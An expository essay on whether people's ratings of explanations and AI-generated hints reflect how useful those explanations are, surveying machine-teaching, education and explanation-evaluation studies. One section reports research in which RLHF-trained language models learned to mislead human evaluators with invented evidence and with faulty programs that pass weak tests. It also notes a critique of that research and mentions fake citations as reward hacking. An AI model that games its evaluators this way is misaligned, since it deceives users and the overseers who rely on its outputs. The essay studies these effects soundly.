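A person who doesn't represent the features that make an explanation useful might undervalue it for the same reason. Suppose a beginner compares two plans for fixing a program, one of which starts by writing a test. She sees the extra step but not how much searching the test will save her, so she prefers the other plan. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Haug and colleagues studied learners that copy behaviour and did not ask anyone to rate an explanation.

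The analogy fails partly because the proposition compares the best policy with every alternative, while a rater usually compares two explanations. A robot that treats the middle cell as bad would correctly rank the best policy above a worse one, because the worse one keeps returning to the middle. People with a limited view may likewise choose the better explanation for the wrong reason.

A person can also gain a new feature by reading an explanation, whereas the robot can't gain one by watching a demonstration. If the beginner reads in the plan that the test will show which part of the program is broken, she may see its value before she starts. She may also trust a teacher whose reasons she doesn't understand. Nothing suggests that people judge explanations by adding up weighted features. The mathematics shows that a competent judge with a limited view can reject the best option, but not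 how often real raters do so.

### Teaching the missing feature

Haug and colleagues let the teacher reduce the risk directly by giving the learner new features. This could mean pointing out something a person hadn't considered or installing another sensor on a car.

The teacher picks the feature that lowers the risk most, demonstrates the policy again and repeats the process. With the robot that recognises only the middle cell, she would teach it to recognise one end and then the other. A single feature recording how far right the robot is would lower the risk to zero at once, because the rewards rise evenly from left to right. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher has to choose from a fixed list without such a feature, since teaching it would amount to telling the learner the reward.

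They tested this method on grids divided into 100 blocks with random rewards, using a new list of 70 teachable features in each of 100 experiments. Learners did much better when the teacher chose features by teaching risk rather than at random. They did slightly better still when she simulated the effect of every available feature on the learner's performance and chose the best, but that took far longer and required her to know how the learner learns. To calculate the teaching risk, she needs to know only the weights and what the learner can't see.

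In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths report that demonstration is more robust than explanation when teacher and learner no longer perceive the same things. This may be because an explanation can refer to something the learner can't perceive, whereas a demonstration at least shows an action to copy.

### Finding out how the learner sees the task

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher and a learner that describe the same items with different features. The teacher doesn't know the learner's features and can't inspect what the learner has learned so far, but can test the learner by asking it to predict the answers for a few items.

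The teacher uses the learner's answers to build a "virtual learner", a model that uses her own features and gives the same answers as the real learner. She then picks the example that would help the virtual learner most. Suppose she describes houses by floor area and age, while the learner predicts their prices from features she doesn't know. Asking about two suitable houses gives her two equations, from which she can work out how much the learner's predictions depend on area and age. With 24 features, she would need 24 questions.

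This method is exact only if the learner answers with numbers. If it answers yes or no, the teacher needs many more questions and can only approximate what it has learned. She may also have to repeat the test before each new example, although she can often reuse the same questions. Regular tests also let her keep track of a learner that forgets, which she couldn't do if she knew only where it started.

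Liu and colleagues tried the method with a simulated learner that had to tell handwritten sevens from nines. The teacher and learner used different sets of 24 features, and the learner gave only yes-or-no answers. It learned about as fast as a learner whose teacher could see everything about it, but fell behind towards the end.

Their theory assumes that each description of an item in the teacher's features corresponds to exactly one in the learner's, so no information is lost between them. Haug and colleagues' robot does lose information, and testing it would not make the best demonstration safe. But testing could still show the teacher what is wrong. If she asked the robot how much reward to expect in each cell, it would give the same answer for all four cells it can't tell apart, and she would know that it needed a way to distinguish them.

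### Accuracy against alignment

A developer may have to choose between an AI teacher that knows the subject better and one that represents it more as the learner does. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares the two qualities using a set-up called GRADE in the published version, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2025).

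The learner sees a grid of cells that belong to hidden categories, such as the grid's four quarters or its columns. For each category, the teacher labels one cell, and the learner has to work out the rest. The teacher sees the same cells, but some of them have swapped places. Representational alignment is the correlation between the distances separating each pair of cells on the teacher's grid and on the learner's. It is 1 if the grids are identical. The teacher may also have an error rate, which is the probability that it has the wrong category for a cell.

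The simulated learners gave each cell the same category as the nearest revealed cell, so the teacher revealed the cell that looked most central in each category. If the teacher's grid differs from the learner's, that cell may be at the edge of the category on the learner's grid. Suppose a 6 × 6 grid is divided into quarters, and the teacher reveals the central cell of three quarters but the outer corner of the fourth. Every label is true, but the learner gets three of the fourth quarter's other eight cells wrong, because they are closer to a revealed cell in a neighbouring quarter.

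In the simulations, learners sometimes did better with a less accurate teacher whose grid resembled their own than with a more accurate one whose grid didn't. Among teachers with the same error rate, learners did better with those whose grids were more like their own, unless the error rate was too high.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then had computer teachers teach 480 people. Some people saw a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells, and others saw a 7 × 7 grid of cartoon dinosaurs arranged by body shape. Each combination of grid and category pattern had six teachers with different levels of alignment, and each teacher taught 20 people. The table shows the correlation between a teacher's alignment and the average accuracy of its learners.

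| | Quarters | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 | 0.86 |

All four correlations are positive, but only 0.91 and 0.86 are statistically significant, and each is based on just six teachers. When the researchers combined quarters and columns, a rise of 0.1 in alignment went with a rise in accuracy of about 2.1 points for blank cells and 1.4 points for dinosaurs. The result for blank cells fell just short of significance.

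Sucholutsky and colleagues report that a teacher with an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8 produced results similar to those of a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3. But the researchers simulated the errors after the experiment, by changing some of the correct answers at random and rescoring people's responses. Nobody learned from a teacher that made errors, so the comparison doesn't show how people would react to wrong labels.

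The size of the trade-off is also doubtful as a general rule. With four categories, an error rate of 0.4 would lower a score of 80% to about 51% under this method. Based on the average figures, raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.8 would add only 7 to 11 points, far too little to make up for that loss. The two teachers could match only in tasks where alignment mattered much more than average or where people's scores were low to begin with.

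Well-aligned teachers had a less consistent advantage when the categories were columns. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people don't expect categories to form columns. Several participants filled in the grid with tile-like patterns instead of matching each cell to the nearest label. So a teacher can see the items as a learner does and still choose poor examples because it is wrong about how the learner will generalise from them. The researchers acknowledge that their model of the learner is highly simplified. They also assumed that people saw the items as the grid laid them out, rather than measuring how similar the dinosaurs looked to each participant.

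Alignment was not much help in assigning learners to teachers either. In one simulation with 1,000 learners and 30 teachers, learners scored 33% on average when assigned at random and 39% when they all had the most accurate teacher. Matching learners to teachers by both accuracy and alignment also produced an average of 39%, while the best possible assignment would have produced 49%. A single alignment score evidently leaves out much of what makes a teacher suit a particular learner.

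Teachers that took account of each learner's own grid did better. They raised the scores of some unusual learners by up to 10 points, as long as they didn't have too many learners at once. All the classes were simulated, and Sucholutsky and colleagues warn against applying the results too broadly to real ones.

### Teachers who overlook what learners believe

People who choose examples for others may not notice that they have misjudged the learner. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it. The other three blocks made no difference. Each person then chose at least three examples to show a learner who knew nothing about the machine.

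The teachers chose about eight examples on average and were confident that these would work, giving an average rating of 6.05 out of 7 and none below 5. Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples and predicted whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners got at least 30 right.

The other half were right 70.6% of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign that they had partly learned the rule. This is doubtful, because the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so someone who always predicted "off" would have been right 74% of the time.

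In their explanations, 45 of the 200 learners described the wrong kind of rule, such as that the blocks had to be a certain distance apart or spell an English word. Many of the teachers had overlooked these possibilities. The teachers knew that only the choice of blocks mattered, and their examples did not rule out the other ideas.

Aboody and colleagues tested the examples on a computer model of an ideal learner. The model identified the right rule from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples when it had 30 simple rules to choose from, but from only five when it had 120. The researchers conclude that the examples were good for a learner with fewer ideas about how the machine might work.

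To test this with people, they showed the same examples to 200 new learners who had first seen how two similar machines worked.

| | No introduction | After seeing two similar machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 85% | 92% |
| Described the right rule | 52% | 75% |
| Described the wrong kind of rule | 45 people | 7 people |

One of the introductory machines needed three blocks together, which is very close to the rule people had to learn, so the introduction may have given them a hint as well as ruling out wrong ideas. Either way, the same examples became more useful. A teacher who rated the examples without knowing what the learners had already seen could not have been right about both groups.

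Knowing the answer may make it harder to imagine what a beginner would think, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had people study trivia questions and estimate what novices knew. Learning the answers made people's estimates less accurate, but getting them to rely less on their own knowledge did not help. Tullis and Feder suggest the main problem is a lack of good clues about what others know. If so, asking raters to imagine themselves as beginners will help less than showing them beginners' actual mistakes.

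### Learning what only the machine knows

An AI may also use concepts that even experts don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, so they tested whether it helped another AI that had no prior knowledge of the concept. They therefore chose what to teach by its measured effect on a learner, which at that stage was a machine, rather than by how sensible it looked to people.

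The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and then saw AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Schut and colleagues did not put the concepts into words, and relied on the players to generalise from the positions.

In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more flexibly. The mathematics of teaching risk would predict something close to this, that the best move looks wrong to people who don't see what it achieves.

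But the grandmasters' comments showed that they came to understand and appreciate AlphaZero's plans. Unlike the robot in the row of cells, they could learn to see what they had been missing. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement could be due to practice. The researchers had also removed any concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Weaker players, who are less able to generalise from a few positions, might need someone to explain the ideas in words.

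## When ratings do track usefulness, and what can replace them

If a teacher knows what a learner can and can't see, they can test an explanation on a simulated learner with the same limits. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations this way in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*. They found that explanations with higher scores got better ratings and helped people more.

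The task was to find treasure hidden on a map. Fifty people saw 24 whole maps and wrote a message for each one, to guide a partner who would see only the area around them. A language model turned each message into guidance for a computer-controlled player, covering which moves to favour and which parts of the map to head for. The player had the same narrow view as the partner. If the guidance led nowhere, the language model interpreted the message again. Each message then received a score:

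score = γ × share of attempts that succeeded − β × length of the shortest successful path − α × average number of interpretations

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. A vague message such as "somewhere near the middle" scores badly because the player has to keep reinterpreting it.

For each map, the researchers used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message. Fifty new people looked at the maps and rated how helpful each message was for finding the treasure. Another 150 people searched for the treasure with one message per map, and 50 searched without any.

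With each increase in message quality, ratings rose by about 18 points, apparently out of 100, and people's paths became 3.65 steps shorter. People with messages took an average of 7.7 fewer steps than people without them. If the three quality levels are evenly spaced, the bad messages saved about four steps and the good ones about 11.

Messages that told people what to do also led to better results and got higher ratings. People took about 25 steps with these messages and 34 with the others. Messages that only described where the treasure was had an average rating of 25, compared with 62 for those that only gave actions and 64 for those that did both. Length made almost no difference to the ratings once Zhou and colleagues accounted for the score.

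### Why the ratings worked here

The raters could see the whole map, so they could trace where a message would lead. People choosing between two plans for a maths problem don't yet know the answer and can't easily trace where each plan would lead.

The differences between messages were also large, because the researchers had picked messages from different parts of the range. Suppose a judge's estimates of how many steps each message will save have a standard deviation of five steps around the truth. She will correctly rank a good and a bad message that differ by 7.3 steps about 85% of the time, but she will correctly rank two messages that differ by one step only 56% of the time. Her estimates are equally accurate in both cases, but in an experiment on close alternatives she would seem to be guessing. This may partly explain why people did so badly with the plans in Planorama, where the same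 model had written both plans in each pair.

Ratings don't always track usefulness, even when the difference in usefulness is large. The Harvard students underrated the active classes, apparently because the work felt hard. The raters in the navigation study, by contrast, could see directly whether a message led to the treasure.

The agreement is also between averages for three groups of messages. About 50 people used each message, far more than the seven who used each plan in Planorama, but the study does not report whether the better-rated messages within a group led to shorter paths. It does describe 34 messages on which the raters and the computer player disagreed. Nineteen worked well for the player but were not rated highly, and 15 were rated highly but did not work well for the player. The second kind were about twice as long and more often gave exact numbers of steps. Zhou and colleagues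 think the language model had trouble interpreting these detailed directions. The paths people took with the 34 messages would show whether the raters or the player had been right, but the study does not report those paths separately.

People wrote all the messages, so the study also doesn't show whether raters would do as well with AI explanations, which can be fluent but wrong.

### Students, experts and models as judges

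Experts might be better than students at recognising useful hints. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups' ratings of hints written by GPT-4 in an online Python course. Students could ask for hints and rate each as helpful or unhelpful. After the course, two experienced teachers jointly rated the same hints, counting a hint as high-quality if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and left the student some of the work.

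| | Experts: high-quality | Experts: low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Student: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students and experts agreed on 91 of the 139 hints, or 65%. Because both groups approved of most hints, they would have agreed on 53% even if their judgments had been unrelated.

Phung and colleagues tried to explain the 37 cases in which experts approved of a hint that the student had found unhelpful. In ten, the student seemed to want more detail than the experts thought wise. In eight, the hint addressed the wrong concern. For example, one student had written that the problem was merging several spreadsheets, but the hint was about whether the file path was correct. In four cases the hint repeated earlier ones, in another four it didn't suit the student's progress, and in 11 the researchers could find no reason.

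Neither group was clearly the better judge. A student who wants more of the answer may be asking for help that will leave her less prepared for an exam, as the ordinary chatbot left students in Turkey. But the student with the spreadsheets knew what she was stuck on, and the experts' criteria didn't cover it. When the researchers added criteria such as whether a hint addressed the student's main concern, the experts rejected all 16 hints with such problems. The researchers had derived the new criteria from those same hints, so this was not an independent test. Phung and colleagues did not check either set of ratings against whether students fixed their programs or learned more, and they say classroom trials are needed.

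*Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) compared expert ratings with students' progress. It found that 78% of the hints experts had labelled high-quality moved students forward. That figure alone doesn't show that experts can recognise a useful hint, because students might have progressed as often with hints the experts rejected, or with none. *Howzat?* (2024) instead uses expert judgement to compare AI hints with hints from human experts. It argues that if the AI hints are judged better, they improve on what students have now and are therefore useful. This conclusion follows only if the judges can tell which hints will help.

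Language models can also act as judges, though GPT-4o was only slightly better than people at picking useful plans. How developers use a model may matter more than which model they use. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler simulation, in which the language model read a message and chose each move directly. Its results added almost nothing to the full score in predicting people's ratings.

### When ratings become the training target

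A weak link between ratings and usefulness matters more once a developer selects for high ratings. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.2, both follow a bell curve, and the developer keeps the best-rated of every ten explanations. The chosen explanations will be rated about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but their usefulness will be only about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Most of the increase in ratings will come from other qualities that raters like.

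Training can also teach a model new ways to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests.

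People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
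| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. In the second row, people did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that people wrote. People used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

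Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut off the passages so early that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

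Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with general preferences, using a newer model, the full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing information, but their check doesn't fully support this. When they removed the information again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or one of the other changes must therefore have mattered too.

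They did not repeat the human part of the study and accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators often can't check everything. The original paper did not mention this. Its measurements still show that a model trained to please a judge who can't check the facts can fool people, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

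Raters who can read an explanation but can't see its effect on a user are in a similar position to those reward models. Giving the raters more to read would not show them that effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related point that someone has to check an answer's references to tell whether it is well sourced or only looks that way, and that training on preferences skips this check because it is expensive.

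### Alternatives to ratings before use

Developers can move from opinion towards measurement by several routes.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after use | Low if people are using the explanation anyway | People don't know how they would have done without it |
| Testing people, then asking for ratings | A test for every rater | People may credit the explanation with their own success |
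| Measuring results on a sample | Hundreds of uses for each comparison | Too slow and expensive for every explanation |
| Simulated students | Mainly computing time | They may not learn as people do |
| Combining ratings with results | Both kinds of data | Needs an estimate of how accurate each is |

Ratings given after use track usefulness better when the developer assigns explanations at random and compares the groups' average ratings. Each group then has the same mix of easy and hard problems, so a useless hint can't get higher ratings because it came with easier problems. It could still get higher ratings by making people feel more successful than they were. Testing people and showing them their results before they rate the hint reduces that risk, but the developer can then compare the test scores directly. Ratings are then mainly useful for what the test doesn't cover, such as whether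 people found the hint annoying.

Measuring results is expensive if the aim is to find the better explanation in every pair. Suppose one hint leads 70% of people to the right answer and another leads 60%. A developer would need to test each hint on about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Planorama study cost about 90 cents per use of a plan. At that price, testing one pair would cost about $640, and testing 150 pairs would cost nearly $100,000.

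Checking whether ratings can be trusted is much cheaper. The developer can spread the same 700 uses over hundreds of pairs of hints, and compare how often people succeed with the hints raters preferred and with those they rejected. If people succeed 70% of the time with the preferred hints and 60% with the rejected ones, she will probably detect the difference for the same $640. Detecting a 5-point advantage would take about four times as many uses. She would have to repeat the check after training a model on the ratings, because training may change what the highly rated hints are like. These costs are for short questions with clear answers, and a study of what students remember months later would cost far more.

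### Simulated students

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues replaced the people in a forward simulation test with machine-learning models. A "teacher" model classified film reviews, and "student" models learned to predict its output from examples. For some students, the examples also included the words an explanation technique had highlighted. As in Hase and Bansal's design, no explanations were provided during the test.

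This allowed the researchers to train students on thousands of examples. They also ran a small test with 30 people, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 new ones. The table shows how often each kind of student was right. Attention explanations highlight the words that the teacher model internally gave the most weight.

| Words highlighted | Simulated students (2,000 examples) | People |
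|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | not tested |
| At random | 92.4% | 75% |
| By LIME | 92.6% | 68% |
| By attention | 95.2% | 69% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the teacher was wrong on half of the reviews in the test with people. Attention was the best technique for this simulated student and most of the others. People did no better with it than with random highlighting, but each group had only about ten people and none of the differences was significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats the two sets of results as clearly different, but the test was too small to show that. Its remedy, giving the simulated user the same information a real one would have, is still sensible.

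Rankings of explanations were fairly similar across simulated students, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. But the students were all language-processing models trained on many examples, so they could share a way of learning that people don't have. In one method, for example, the researchers trained the student to put internal weight on the highlighted words, which nobody can do with a person.

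Even two tests that both use models can disagree. Hong and Roth compared two models, one that read explanations while making predictions and one trained on explanations beforehand. When the explanations were highlighted evidence in a fixed template, those that helped the first model more did not reliably help the second, and sometimes helped it less. A person who reads a single explanation before making a decision is probably more like the first model.

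In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues used simulated students to improve explanations as well as test them. Their program repeatedly trains a student with a teacher model's explanations, checks how well the student predicts the teacher's output without them, and adjusts the explanations to make the next student do better. Students trained on 500 film reviews with these explanations matched the teacher 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for students trained without explanations and 84.8% for those trained with the best existing technique. The gain was much smaller for images, from 81.2% to 83.1% with the smallest training set.

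The resulting explanations also seemed more plausible to people. Three volunteers ranked explanations of image classifications by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision, and they ranked the new ones highest. Training explanations to teach a model evidently does not have to make them less plausible. But Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether the explanations taught people anything.

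The navigation study provides the best evidence that a simulated user can stand in for a real one, since messages that helped the computer player more also shortened people's paths. The designers knew that a real partner was limited mainly by how much of the map they could see, so they could limit the computer player in the same way. It is much harder to specify what a beginner in programming does and doesn't understand.

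### Combining ratings with results

A developer can also treat ratings and results as two imperfect measures of usefulness, as the researchers did with memory aids for vocabulary. Suppose ratings identify the more useful of two hints 60% of the time, a small experiment does so 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 53% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 74% of the time. When they disagree, the experiment is right only 55% of the time.

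Adding the ratings does not help the developer pick more winners, because she should follow the experiment whenever the two disagree. But the experiment's results are more reliable where the ratings agree with them, so she could train a model only on those pairs. This works only if the ratings contain information about which hint is better. If they were right 52% of the time, agreement would raise the accuracy of the experiment's choices from 65% to only 67%. The gain would be even smaller if people tend to like the hints that do well by luck.

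### Why ratings are still worth collecting

An explanation can't help people who ignore it:

average benefit = share of people who use it × usefulness to those who do

How much a hint helps a class depends partly on how many students read it. A hint that raises success by 10 percentage points but is read by only 30% of students would add 3 points across the class, while one that raises success by 5 points and is read by 80% would add 4. In the Python course, only 34 of the 74 students turned the hints on at all. Phung and colleagues argue that good feedback has to be sound by teachers' standards and seem helpful to students. Developers can count how many people use a hint once it is available, but ratings may show earlier that people will avoid it.

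Developers learn more from ratings when people also say what was wrong. The student with the spreadsheets had described the problem before seeing the hint. When the researchers gave that description to GPT-4, it wrote a new hint about how the program handled sheets. An "unhelpful" rating alone would not have shown them what to change.

Measuring results also means giving people explanations that may mislead them. Phung and colleagues note that expert ratings let developers improve hints without exposing students to early versions that contain mistakes. Experts can first reject plainly wrong hints. Developers can then test the rest on students, since the differences between those hints are likely to be too small for anyone to judge by reading.
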